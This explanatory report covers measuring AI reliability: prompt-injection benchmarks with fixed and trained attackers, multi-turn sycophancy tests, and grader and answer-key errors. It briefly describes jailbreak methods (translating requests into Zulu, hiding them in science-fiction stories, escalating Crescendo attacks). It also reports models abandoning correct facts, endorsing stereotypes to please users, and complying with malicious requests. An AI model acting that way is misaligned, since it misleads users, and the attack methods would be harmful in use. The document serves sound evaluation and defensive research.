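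Gray Swan builds its benchmark from attacks it collects in public competitions. Models targeted in those competitions tend to score worse because many of the attacks were tailored to them. Anthropic therefore reports results only for models that the competitions did not target. This makes the comparison between those models fairer, but also means that none of them has faced attacks designed for it.

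An attack success rate of zero may mean only that the test set lacks an attack that would work. According to *FrontierBreach*, the security company PromptArmor's description of its own benchmark, that benchmark is the only known one with an attack that succeeds against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. If that is right, the model was vulnerable despite its perfect scores on the other benchmarks.

### Claude Fable 5.1 against recorded attacks

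The Fable 5.1 system card reports prompt injection tests with both fixed and trained attackers, so the two can be compared. Fable 5.1 is a recent model, but Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced its successor on 9 November.

The fixed set came from Gray Swan's benchmark. It has 1,804 recorded attacks in 37 scenarios that involve coding, using software tools or operating a computer through its screen. The attacks were chosen because they worked against several models. The table gives the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once.

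| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Among other companies' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the best result, at 9.2% after 15 attempts. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

The Fable 5.1 figures come from only five successful attacks in 7,124 runs. Even if we treat the runs as independent, the 95% Wilson interval for the success rate of a single attempt is 0.03% to 0.16%. Fifteen attempts are also too few to tell us much about how the risk is spread. If every attempt had the same 0.6% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts would be 8.6%, not far above the 6.5% for Fable 5.

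The average combines environments with different rates. At 15 attempts, the rate for Fable 5.1 was 4.1% when it operated a computer through the screen, 0.3% in coding and zero in tool use. The gap was wider for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. VentureBeat reported that all 200 attack attempts on it failed in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a computer through the screen without extra safeguards, the attack success rate was 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200.

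### The same models against trained attackers

For a harder test, Gray Swan trained an AI attacker on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models. It then ran the attacker, without further training, against the newer models on the same scenarios, with 200 attempts per scenario. Gray Swan later built a stronger attacker with longer training and more varied attacks. The table gives results with the models' extended reasoning on and no special protection against prompt injection.

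| Model | First attacker: successful attempts | First attacker: scenarios broken | Stronger attacker: successful attempts | Stronger attacker: scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 86.87% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 |

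In the coding part of the fixed benchmark, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 0.3% of the time. Here, more than half of the stronger attacker's individual attempts succeeded. The scenarios differ, so the comparison isn't exact, but extra attempts can't explain the gap because the second figure is a rate per attempt.

Using a stronger attacker also changed the ranking. Opus 5 was more resistant than Fable 5.1 to the first attacker but less resistant to the stronger one. Sonnet 5 looked fairly safe against the first attacker, which succeeded in 7 scenarios, but the stronger attacker succeeded in 36.

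Some scenarios were much harder to break than others. The first attacker broke Opus 5 in 27 of the 40 scenarios. If every attempt had had the same 2.68% chance of success, it would almost certainly have broken at least 38.

These tests could overstate the danger from real attackers, because the test attackers trained on the same scenarios used in the tests. A real attacker usually doesn't know the details of the target system and risks detection with each attempt. The tests could also understate the danger, because the first attacker did not train against Fable 5.1, and one that did might have succeeded more often.

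The results also describe a product more than a single model, because the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers when a safety filter flags a request to Fable 5.1 as related to cyberattacks. With the first attacker, Opus 4.8 supplied 95% of the valid responses. With the stronger attacker, it handled about 64% of requests, including all those that led to a successful attack. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack.

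By the rule of three, no successes in 2,826 independent attempts would put the risk of success below about 0.1% per attempt. That limit doesn't apply to attacks in general, because Fable 5.1 answered only requests that passed the filter, and these may have contained weaker attacks. Those requests also came from at most 40 scenarios, so they were not independent.

### What safeguards change

Anthropic also tested the models with probes, which check material for injected instructions before the model acts on it. Against the stronger attacker, the probes cut the share of successful attempts on Fable 5.1 from 56.87% to 12.80%. But the number of scenarios the attacker broke fell only from 38 to 36, because an attacker with 200 attempts can break a scenario even if most attempts fail.

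Whether the success rate per attempt or the share of scenarios broken matters more depends on the attacker's goal. If an attacker sends the same malicious email to a thousand inboxes, every agent that obeys it adds to the damage, so the success rate per attempt is the better guide. Cutting that rate by three quarters would prevent about three quarters of the breaches. The share of scenarios broken is more useful when the attacker wants to steal one password from one company, because one success is enough.

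Success rates per attempt and per scenario can rank models differently. In a test with 14 computer-use scenarios and 200 attempts at each, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded twice in 2,800 attempts (0.07%). The two successes were in different scenarios, so the attacker succeeded in 14% of scenarios. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded five times, but always in the same scenario. Anthropic notes that the difference in successful attempts is too small to distinguish from chance.

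Anthropic tested Fable 5.1's resistance to attacks during web browsing, making ten attempts in each of 110 scenarios. Testers had developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. Without safeguards, 2.64% of attempts succeeded, with at least one success in 10 scenarios. With stronger safeguards, which combined probes with a second filter that blocks dangerous actions, no attempt succeeded. If the 110 scenarios were a random sample of similar ones, up to 2.7% of all such scenarios could still be breakable within ten attempts. The test provides less evidence about attackers who adapt to the safeguards, since these attacks targeted an earlier model.

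A model can resist hidden instructions (prompt injection) and still comply with malicious requests from users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. But when it worked as an agent without the usual extra safeguards, it refused malicious requests from users less often than any other model in the comparison.

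## Holding a position under pressure in a conversation

Suppose the assistant refuses the third payment extension. The customer disagrees, then insists, then says a manager has approved it. The model receives each new message along with the conversation so far, including its own refusals and any concessions. The chance that it gives way at the fourth turn therefore depends on the first three, so the formulas for independent attack attempts don't apply.

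Sycophancy is a model's tendency to side with the user at the expense of the truth. Most tests use either questions with a known answer or a position that the model should defend.

### One challenge

The simplest measure is the share of answers a model changes after a single challenge. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an early experiment in which ten models, asked only "are you sure?", changed an average of 46% of their answers across seven tasks.

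A model may also change its answer when someone simply asks again. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, therefore replay each conversation with and without the line of pushback, and subtract:

effect of the line = share changed with it − share changed without it

On some arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed as many as 26% of its answers with no pushback at all.

The kind of pushback matters too. In tests with 240 short moral stories, some pushback stated the opposite verdict and some challenged the model's verdict without offering another. GPT-5-mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often after an opposing opinion than after no pushback, but only 5 points more often after a mild challenge. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 13 and 22 points. Across ten models, the ranking under opposing opinions was almost unrelated to the ranking under challenges,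 with an average correlation of −0.01. A test with only one kind of pushback therefore can't rank models on resistance to pressure in general.

Huang and Zhang also asked each model for its verdict 21 times without pressure. An opposing opinion had an effect about 40 points larger on stories where those verdicts were split than on stories where all 21 agreed. But in the three models that opinions influenced most, the stories with unanimous verdicts still accounted for about half of the total effect, because there were so many of them.

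### Several turns

Over a longer conversation, an evaluator can record the turn of the first change, the number of changes, or a score that gives early turns more weight. Li, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Firm or Fickle?*, propose a score of the third kind, called position-weighted consistency:

PWC = Σ γ^i × s(i), for i from 0 to the last reply

Here s(i) is 1 if reply i is right and 0 if it is wrong, and reply 0 is the initial answer. The discount γ must be below one half so that each reply counts for more than all later replies combined. The table uses the paper's value of 0.45 for four conversations, each with a right initial answer followed by eight challenges.

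| Replies to the eight challenges | First change | Number of changes | Share right | PWC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All right | None | 0 | 8/8 | 1.82 |
| Right once, then wrong seven times | 2 | 1 | 1/8 | 1.45 |
| Wrong once, then right seven times | 1 | 2 | 7/8 | 1.37 |
| All wrong | 1 | 1 | 0/8 | 1.00 |

The second conversation scores higher than the third, even though the model in the third recovered immediately and stayed correct. This ordering makes sense if the user acts on the first replies, but it poorly suits a user who reads only the final answer, because that answer has a weight of less than 0.002.

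*Firm or Fickle?* tested six models on 700 multiple-choice questions and measured consistency only where the initial answer was right. The eight challenges included "Are you sure?", an insult, a claim of expertise and a specific wrong answer. In one experiment, the user repeated the same challenge eight times. In the other, the user made each challenge once, in random order.

GPT-4o held out longest, with an average first change at round 6.84 and a PWC of 1.69. Gemini 1.5 Flash was the weakest, at 3.88 and 1.25. The round averages appear to count a conversation with no change as 9. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best initial accuracy, at 85%, but ranked fifth by round of first change. When the challenges varied, its accuracy was 77% after the first, 49% after the fourth and 64% after the fifth, a recovery that a measure stopping at the first change would miss.

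*Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) introduced SYCON-Bench, which instead uses 500 open-ended conversations, each with five user messages. Some are debates in which the model has instructions to defend a position and the user disagrees four times in identical words, without giving any argument. The others start from a question that assumes a stereotype or a false claim, which the user then defends.

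The benchmark's main measure is Turn of Flip. Some averages are below 1, so this measure evidently counts the replies before the first failure, from 0 to 5. The table shows five of the 17 models, all now old.

| Model | Debate: replies before failure | Debate: changes of side | Stereotype: replies before failure | False fact: replies before failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.83 | 2.63 | 0.72 | 1.93 |
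| Qwen2.5-72B | 4.90 | 0.02 | 1.32 | 2.35 |
| GPT-4o | 4.67 | 0.08 | 1.23 | 2.92 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.47 | 0.25 | 2.73 | 2.92 |
| o3-mini | 4.97 | 0.01 | 2.31 | 2.98 |

The larger models almost never abandoned an assigned position in a debate, but they failed much sooner when nobody had told them what to defend. Some of those failures came in the first reply, before any pressure, so the average mixes models that gave in to pressure with models that never objected.

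Hong and colleagues asked the models directly about each false claim they had missed, to check whether ignorance explained the misses. Depending on the model, 51% to 75% of the answers correctly called the claim false. The models evidently knew the facts in those cases, but ignorance could explain much of the rest.

A user can also change the request gradually. The customer might ask the model to waive a late fee, then to allow a few extra days, and finally to set a new payment date that amounts to a third extension. No single reply reverses an earlier one, so the evaluator has to decide before the test which action counts as giving way.

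### Conversations that end early

The average turn at which a model first changes its position is hard to interpret when many conversations end without a change. In some, the model holds its position until the test's last turn. Others end sooner because the user leaves, the server fails or the conversation becomes too long for the model. Medical researchers use survival analysis to deal with the same problem when patients leave a trial.

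The hazard at turn t, written h(t), is the share of conversations that give way at that turn, out of those still running and still holding just before it. The estimated share that holds beyond turn t is the product of the chances of getting through each turn:

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

Suppose an evaluator starts 100 conversations. The model abandons its position at turn 2 in 10 of them and at turn 3 in 18 more. Another 12 conversations then end early, which leaves 60, and the model abandons its position at turn 4 in 15 of those.

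| Turn | Running and holding before the turn | Give way | Hazard | Estimated share still holding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 10 | 10% | 90% |
| 3 | 90 | 18 | 20% | 72% |
| 4 | 60 | 15 | 25% | 54% |

With survival analysis, the estimated share of conversations that hold through turn 4 is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 54%. This method includes the 12 conversations that ended early up to turn 3, then assumes that they would have given way at turn 4 at the same rate as the other 60, which means three of the 12. Counting every conversation except the 43 that gave way as having held gives 57%, which assumes that all 12 would have held at turn 4. Leaving the 12 out gives 45 of 88, or 51%, but ignores that they held through turn 3.

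The assumption fails if the reason for leaving is related to the risk. The 54% estimate is too low if customers give up because the assistant clearly won't move, and too high if they leave satisfied after a partial concession that the grader doesn't count. With 12 early endings, the true share for these 100 conversations must lie between 45% and 57%, and an evaluator can report that range beside the estimate. If no conversation ends early, the plain count and the survival estimate agree.

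In *Time-To-Inconsistency*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) applied survival analysis to 36,951 turns from nine models, using the questions and challenges from *Firm or Fickle?*. They kept only conversations with a right initial answer and recorded the first wrong reply within eight turns. The risk of a first wrong reply was much higher when a user message differed sharply in meaning from the previous one. But the messages came from eight fixed templates, and the analysis did not account for the type of challenge, so a large difference in meaning may partly indicate a more effective challenge.

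They also found that a larger total change in meaning over a conversation was associated with longer survival, and concluded that models adapt. This conclusion is less secure because the total can only grow while the conversation continues. One of their two methods summarises whole conversations, so it could show this association even if the changes had no effect.

Survival estimates can also warn of trouble during a conversation. The chance that a conversation holding after turn t gives way within the next two turns is

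1 − S(t + 2) / S(t)

In the worked example, a conversation that has survived turn 2 has a 1 − 0.54/0.90 = 40% chance of failing at turn 3 or 4. *Time-To-Inconsistency* tested alerts based on this formula on 140 held-out conversations. In 76% of the conversations that failed, an alert came before the first wrong answer, typically two turns ahead. Alerts also appeared in 19% of the conversations that did not fail. Nobody acted on the alerts, so the test does not show whether acting on them would have prevented failures.

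### Current models over 25 turns

A five-turn test can make a model look much firmer than a longer test would. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 play a confidently mistaken user for up to 25 turns. This simulated user read each reply and chose among 24 tactics, such as an emotional appeal or a claim that everybody knows the fact. Half of the 200 starting questions contained a false belief, and the other half contained a stereotype. The table shows the percentage of conversations in which each model had collapsed by a given turn.

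| Model | False belief: turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 25 | Stereotype: turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 45 | 65 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 62 | 74 | 9 | 15 | 21 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 76 | 92 | 30 | 46 | 55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 93 | 97 | 41 | 54 | 62 |

GPT-5.6 Terra endorsed a stereotype in none of the conversations by turn 5 and in a fifth of them by turn 25. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro seemed equally resistant to false beliefs at turn 5 but were 17 points apart at turn 10. The false-belief figures include the 2% to 8% of conversations in which the first reply already lacked the correct fact.

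The total number of conversations in which the model gives way keeps rising, but the hazard, which is the rate of giving way among the conversations that remain, falls. On false beliefs, Claude Sonnet 5 gave way between turns 5 and 10 in 20 of the 58 remaining conversations, but between turns 20 and 25 in only 2 of the remaining 28. As with repeated attacks, the model probably gives way first in the easy cases, so a falling hazard does not mean any particular conversation becomes safer as it goes on.

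These rates depend on the simulated user. DeepSeek V4 Pro's collapse rate on false beliefs at turn 5 was 20% with fixed scripts from SYCON-Bench and 50% against the adapting user. Using the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 to play the user lowered the rate at turn 25 from 92% to 75%. DeepSeek's own temperature had little effect, as the rate stayed between 91% and 93% at all four settings tested.

A model counts as having collapsed only if it states the false belief or stereotype as a general truth in its own voice. In one conversation about a national stereotype, a model told the user they need not believe the stereotype but should act as if everyone in the country were out to get them. The judge, also Claude Sonnet 5, did not count this as collapse. To record such partial concessions, the judge also scored each reply from 4 (firm) to 0 (collapsed). Tang and colleagues average these scores over all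 25 turns, counting every turn after a collapse as zero, and divide by 4. On stereotypes, GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.83 and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.74, although their collapse rates at turn 25 were almost equal.

The judge's score fell on 44% of turns with an emotional appeal, compared with 22% of turns with plain disagreement. However, the simulated user chose its own tactics and may have turned to emotion when the model was already wavering. Choosing tactics at random would settle whether the emotional appeals caused the difference. The best tactic may also depend on the length of the conversation. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested five models that handle images and found that appeals to authority worked better than social pressure in a single message, but social pressure worked better when the user kept it up.

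Where the model's written reasoning was available, it still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of collapses, depending on the model and the type of question, so forgetting the facts does not explain most collapses. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, eventually agreed that traffic lights detect cars by weight. Its reasoning had identified this as false and planned a correction, but the reply left the correction out.

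### Instructions that arrive in pieces

Tang and colleagues ran each conversation once, so their results can't show how much the same conversation might vary between runs. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, simulated each conversation ten times. Their simulated users reveal the task bit by bit, as people often do, but never disagree or insist.

One of the tasks is a school mathematics problem about how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs. In the ordinary version, the model gets the whole problem at once. In the other version, the user first asks how long it will be before the boy is ready, then gives his speed, his target and the melting rate in later messages.

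Laban and colleagues score each run from 0 to 100 and define two measures:

aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Suppose ten runs of one conversation score 20, 35, 40, 55, 60, 65, 70, 80, 85 and 95. The average is 60.5. With linear interpolation, the 90th percentile is 86 and the 10th is 33.5. Aptitude is the 90th percentile, 86, and unreliability is the difference between the two percentiles, 52.5.

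"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" tested 15 models on 600 instructions covering programming, databases, software tools, mathematics, table captions and summaries. Splitting each instruction across several messages lowered average performance by 39%. Aptitude, the score in a model's good runs, fell by 16%. Unreliability, the gap between good and bad runs of the same task, rose by 112% to an average of about 50 points. Putting the pieces back into one message preserved 95% of the original performance, so the rewording was not the main cause. The models often attempted a full answer too early, assumed the missing details and then kept relying on that answer.

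The drop is probably an underestimate, because the simulation stopped as soon as any attempt was right, so a model got several chances when its instructions were split. In a smaller test with two models, splitting an instruction into two pieces caused most of the rise in unreliability.

The two percentiles are less informative for the four tasks that Laban and colleagues graded as right or wrong. With ten runs, a task that succeeds anywhere from two to eight times has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100. One success or one failure in ten gives an unreliability of 10. If the chance of success fell from 90% to 60% on every task, expected unreliability would rise from about 30 to 96, while aptitude would stay close to 100. An even loss of performance would therefore produce a large rise in unreliability and a small fall in aptitude. The result shows that the models could often still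 solve the tasks, but it doesn't show that a separate source of randomness had appeared.

Lowering the temperature did little to help when instructions came in pieces. Unreliability stayed around 30 even when both the model and the simulated user ran at temperature zero. With complete instructions, lowering the temperature reduced GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8. Repeating all the information in a final message raised GPT-4o's average on four tasks from 59% to 77%, still well below the 93% it achieved with complete instructions. This remedy would be hard to use in a real system, because nobody knows in advance which message will be the last.

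### When changing the answer is right

A model that never changes its answer would get a perfect score on most of the measures above, but users could not correct its mistakes. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) distinguishes regressive changes (from right to wrong) from progressive ones (from wrong to right). According to *PARROT* (2025), an earlier study called SycEval found that models changed about 58% of their answers under pressure, mostly from wrong to right.

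A fair test includes both right and wrong first answers, and challenges both with and without a good reason. In the insurance case, the four combinations might look like this:

| First answer | Challenge | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| Right: refuses the extension | The customer insists | Keep refusing |
| Right: refuses the extension | Corrected records show only one earlier arrangement | Approve it |
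| Wrong: approves the extension | A colleague points to the two earlier arrangements | Withdraw the approval |
| Wrong: approves the extension | "Are you sure?" | Check the records and correct the mistake |

The evaluator reports the rate of change for each combination, along with the rate when there is no challenge. Combining these rates into one figure hides the trade-off between keeping right answers and correcting wrong ones. Suppose Model X changes 10% of its right answers and corrects 20% of its wrong ones, while Model Y changes 30% and corrects 90%. X does better on a test limited to right first answers. But if 60% of each model's first answers are right, X ends with 62% right and Y with 78%. X ends with more right answers than Y only when more than about 78% of first answers are right.

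The scoring rules in *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) distinguish giving way to pressure from changing a view for good reason. In one example, a team lead suspects that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose, and the model replies that nothing proves this. The model should keep its view if the team lead says "I need you to take my side", but change it if the team lead produces a verified message in which the colleague admits it. Refusing to change it in the second case counts as a failure. Pulipaka and colleagues criticise SYCON-Bench for not making this distinction.

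Huang and Zhang's arithmetic test shows that the overall rate at which a model changes its answers under pressure can hide opposite behaviour. When the user asserted the opposite answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 abandoned wrong answers 51 percentage points more often than right ones. Its replies usually showed new calculations, most of which ended in the correct answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned right answers 16.5 percentage points more often than wrong ones, mostly without showing any calculation.

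Making a model less likely to abandon correct answers under pressure can also make it less likely to correct wrong ones. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), the user asserted a correct answer to half the questions, all of which the model had got wrong, and an incorrect answer to the rest. Models that accepted more false assertions also accepted more true ones, with a correlation of 0.90 among models with downloadable weights. We should partly expect this, because an assertion without evidence carries no sign of whether it is true. But *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) compared unsupported pressure with real evidence, and found that methods for making models yield less to pressure often made them respond less to evidence too.

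Experiments in which the pressure comes from other AI models suggest that it helps to let a model check the answer for itself. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) found that unanimous wrong answers from these peers misled models more than unanimous right answers corrected them. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) found that models resisted a wrong majority best where they could do this, while an instruction to stand firm made them accept fewer wrong answers but reject more right ones. The insurance assistant could check by looking at the customer's payment history again before each reply.

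## Checking the grader and the metric

The formulas for pass^k and attack success assume that the grader judges every trial correctly. A grader that errs 1% of the time has little effect on the result of a single trial. But when one failure or one success decides the result of a whole set of trials, each extra trial adds another chance that a grading error will decide it.

### How grader errors compound

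Take a model that refuses every harmful request, and a grader that wrongly reports a successful attack for 1% of harmless responses. If these errors are independent, the grader gets 100 responses in a row right with probability 0.99^100, or 37%. So

reported ASR@100 = 1 − 0.99^100 = 63%

even though no attack ever worked.

The opposite error puts a ceiling on pass^k. If a grader wrongly fails 1% of right answers, an assistant that never makes a mistake gets 20 passes in a row with probability

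reported pass^20 = 0.99^20 = 82%

No improvement to the assistant can raise its expected score above that ceiling. To raise the ceiling to 99%, the evaluator needs a grader that wrongly fails at most about one in 2,000 correct answers.

Let s be the share of successful trials that the grader passes, and f the share of failed trials that it wrongly passes. A task with a true success probability of p then appears to have

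p′ = s × p + f × (1 − p)

and the metrics raise p′ to the power k. With p = 0.9, a grader that passes every success but also a fifth of the failures gives p′ = 0.92. The reported pass^20 is 19%, when the true figure is 12%.

Errors tied to a particular task don't compound in this way. A wrong answer key for one task in 100 lowers the score by at most one percentage point, whether k is 1 or 20. An evaluator therefore needs to know how often the grader errs and whether it errs on the same tasks each time. Regrading stored responses reveals random errors, and comparing the grader's verdicts with those of careful people reveals the repeated ones.

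Human review is most useful where one verdict decides the result. In an attack test, only a flagged response can create a false success, so reviewers can remove these errors by reading only the flagged responses. This matters most for models that rarely give in to attacks. If a model gives a harmful response once in 1,000 attempts and the grader wrongly flags 1% of safe responses, about 11 responses will be flagged, and only one of them will be harmful. For pass^k, reviewers should start with tasks that failed only once or twice.

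### Grading the same response again

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) graded responses to four automated attacks up to ten times each, using versions of Llama Guard, a model trained to label harmful content. They counted an attack as successful only if every verdict was "harmful". The success rate stayed the same however many verdicts they required when the judge ran at temperature zero, but it was much lower at temperature 1. For Crescendo, an attack that escalates over several turns, the success rate with ten required verdicts was 86% at temperature zero and 32% at temperature 1.

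The evaluation set had only ten prompts (an appendix gives 1,000), each attacked with five random seeds, so these percentages are rough. The ranking of the attacks was more stable than their scores. In the standard set-up, requiring ten verdicts instead of one lowered success rates by 12 to 24 points but didn't change which attack ranked first.

The flat result at temperature zero means that the judge repeats its verdicts, including the wrong ones. Other judges may not be this consistent. The labelling model in Larsen's refusal tests sometimes changed its label for identical text at temperature zero. The fall at temperature 1 includes real successes as well as the false ones to which Monteuuis and colleagues attribute it, because a judge that recognises a harmful response 95% of the time will do so ten times in a row only 60% of the time. Taking the majority of several verdicts discards far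 fewer real successes.

For graders that give a numerical score, the intraclass correlation shows how much of the variation comes from the answers and not from regrading. In *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro graded 20 solutions to a spaceflight problem five times each. The correlation was 0.75 for a single grading, with a 95% interval of 0.59 to 0.87. If R is the value for one grading, the value for the average of m gradings is

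mR / (1 + (m − 1)R)

With m = 5 this gives 0.94, which matches the study's result. Averaging does nothing about a bias that all five gradings share.

### Comparing graders with people

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four safety judges with human labels on responses to automated attacks. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges were right only slightly more than half the time. These were unusually hard cases. The study labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which leaves out the plain refusals that judges handle well. But a test that needs only one success depends on exactly this kind of response. By the paper's counts, people considered just 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged responses harmful, or 22%. (The paper attaches the percentages to the wrong groups.)

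Correcting for these errors can change which attack looks strongest. One attack on a small Gemma model tries up to 10,000 altered versions of each request and keeps the result the judge scores highest. It had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after *A Coin Flip for Safety* multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged responses that people confirmed. Using several judges did not reliably fix the problem, because on some kinds of request the judges were almost unanimous and wrong. Requiring several flagged responses to a request before counting the attack on it as successful worked better.

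An attack's measured success rate can range from nearly 100% to nearly zero depending on the grader. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* tested attacks that translate a request into a language such as Zulu and translate the reply back. Across 150 combinations of request and model, the success rate was 96.0% with a grader that looks for refusal phrases, 62.7% with a trained classifier, and 2.7% with a Qwen3 model given written scoring instructions. Of 50 replies from one target model, 31 only translated the request back into English, so they contained no refusal phrases but didn't provide what the request asked for.

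No fixed correction would make these graders agree. For an attack that hides the request in a science-fiction story, the classifier gave a success rate of 0% and the Qwen3 grader gave 37%. The study did not check the Qwen3 grader against independent labels either, so the true rate for the translation attack may not be 2.7%.

When a rule can be written exactly, a program checks it more reliably than a language model. *Claw-Eval* ran fixed rules on the agent's tool calls and the logs of the services it used, then gave a language model the full transcript and the grading code. The model missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the rules had found. When it also received the logs, it missed the same 12 and raised two false alarms. Human reviewers who didn't know which system had flagged each case judged all 12 to be violations.

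For open-ended criteria, the benchmark's model judges gave the same score as people on 95% of 300 sampled items. A task has about seven scored items. If a model graded all of them and its errors were independent, about 30% of runs would have at least one item scored wrongly, though many of these errors would not change whether the run passed.

A grader can also rank answers well while scoring them all too high or too low. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025), model judges' ratings of empathy and helpfulness had reliabilities of 0.73 to 0.91 for the order of responses, but only 0.29 to 0.74 for the actual scores. This kind of error has a limited effect on a ranking by average score, but if there is a pass mark, it causes some answers to pass or fail wrongly.

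Model rankings often stay similar when the grader changes. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which tests whether assistants support people's control over their own decisions, ranked 20 models with four different graders. The rank correlations with the original grader were at least 0.914 for every behaviour. Strict scores are less consistent across graders. In *Claw-Eval*'s conversation tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a pass^3 of 65.8% when Claude Opus 4.6 was both the simulated user and the judge, and 34.2% when GPT-5.4 filled both roles. Claude Opus 4.6 stayed first among the three models tested, but Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from second to third. Because both roles changed together, the result doesn't show how much of the drop in score came from changing the judge.

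### Faulty answer keys

A wrong answer key causes the same grading error in every trial. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a results page for the benchmark's 26 sound airline tasks, describes what was wrong with the other 24. Some keys had wrong passenger details, and some required cancellations that the airline's policy forbids. Other tasks were ambiguous or referred to dates that had already passed. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)* gives results for all 50 tasks. The table shows the average result for the 13 agents listed on each page.

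| Measure | All 50 tasks | 26 sound tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 44% | 62% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Predictability | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Robustness | 0.95 | 0.94 |

If the two pages cover the same agents, those agents passed only about 25% of trials on the faulty tasks. Removing those tasks raised accuracy by 18 points without any change in the agents. Predictability also rose because, as Rabanser and colleagues explain, an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong.

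Outcome consistency hardly changed. An agent that acts correctly every time will always fail a task with a wrong answer key, and the metric scores that as perfectly consistent. Ambiguous tasks, however, can lower the score. A steady consistency score is therefore not evidence that the answer keys are sound. pass^k is more sensitive to bad keys, because every task with an unpassable key lowers the maximum possible score.

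Tasks that several good models always fail are a natural place to look for faulty answer keys. *Taxi* (2026), a system for analysing large collections of agent runs, applied this kind of search to four models that had judged whether 2,737 software warnings were real. All four were wrong on 574 warnings, whereas about 120 would be expected if their errors were independent. Almost half of the 574 came from a single code repository. The cause could be bad labels or a weakness the models share, and only examining the cases can show which.

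*Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) automates the first part of such a review. An agent tests each reference database query by running smaller queries, then writes a report for a human expert. Reviewers should also sample tasks that models pass. If they correct only the answer keys that cause failures, the keys that accept bad answers remain, and scores drift upwards.

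### Moving the pass mark

Many graders give a score between 0 and 1, which the evaluator converts to a pass or a failure. If three runs score 0.72, 0.76 and 0.78, pass^3 is 0 with a pass mark of 0.75 but 1 with a pass mark of 0.70.

*Claw-Eval* uses a pass mark of 0.75 and also recalculates its pass^3 ranking of 14 models at six other marks. Kendall's correlation between two rankings is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Fourteen models form 91 pairs, so we can convert each correlation to an approximate number of reversed pairs.

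| Pass mark | Correlation with the ranking at 0.75 | Pairs reversed, out of 91 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 9 |
| 0.65 | 0.87 | 6 |
| 0.70 | 0.89 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 0.93 | 3 |
| 0.85 | 0.82 | 8 |
| 0.90 | 0.74 | 12 |

The pass^3 ranking is fairly stable for pass marks near the chosen one, but it was more sensitive than the average-score ranking to how the components of each run's score were weighted. When task completion counted for 50% of the score instead of 80%, the correlation with the original ranking was 0.78 for pass^3 and 0.93 for average scores.

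The evaluator should set the pass mark before the first trial, at the level where a user would accept the work. The evaluator can later recalculate the results at nearby marks without running new trials, and a lead that disappears when the mark moves by 0.05 is too fragile to act on.

### Five checks on the metric

Even with a perfect grader, a metric could measure the wrong thing. These five checks test whether the metric behaves as a measure of stability should.

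| Check | Procedure | The metric passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Run the whole evaluation twice on the same tasks with the same settings | The scores differ by less than 2.8 run-to-run standard errors, and this error is small compared with the gaps between models |
| Planted instability | Turn a known share of a dependable agent's successes into failures, first at random and then on fixed tasks | It recovers the known values within its error bars and distinguishes the two patterns |
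| Information beyond accuracy | Predict the metric from pass@1 across many models, separately for two halves of the tasks | The part that pass@1 doesn't explain is similar in both halves |
| Stable rankings | Rank the models at neighbouring values of k, then on another benchmark | Models that are clearly apart keep their order |
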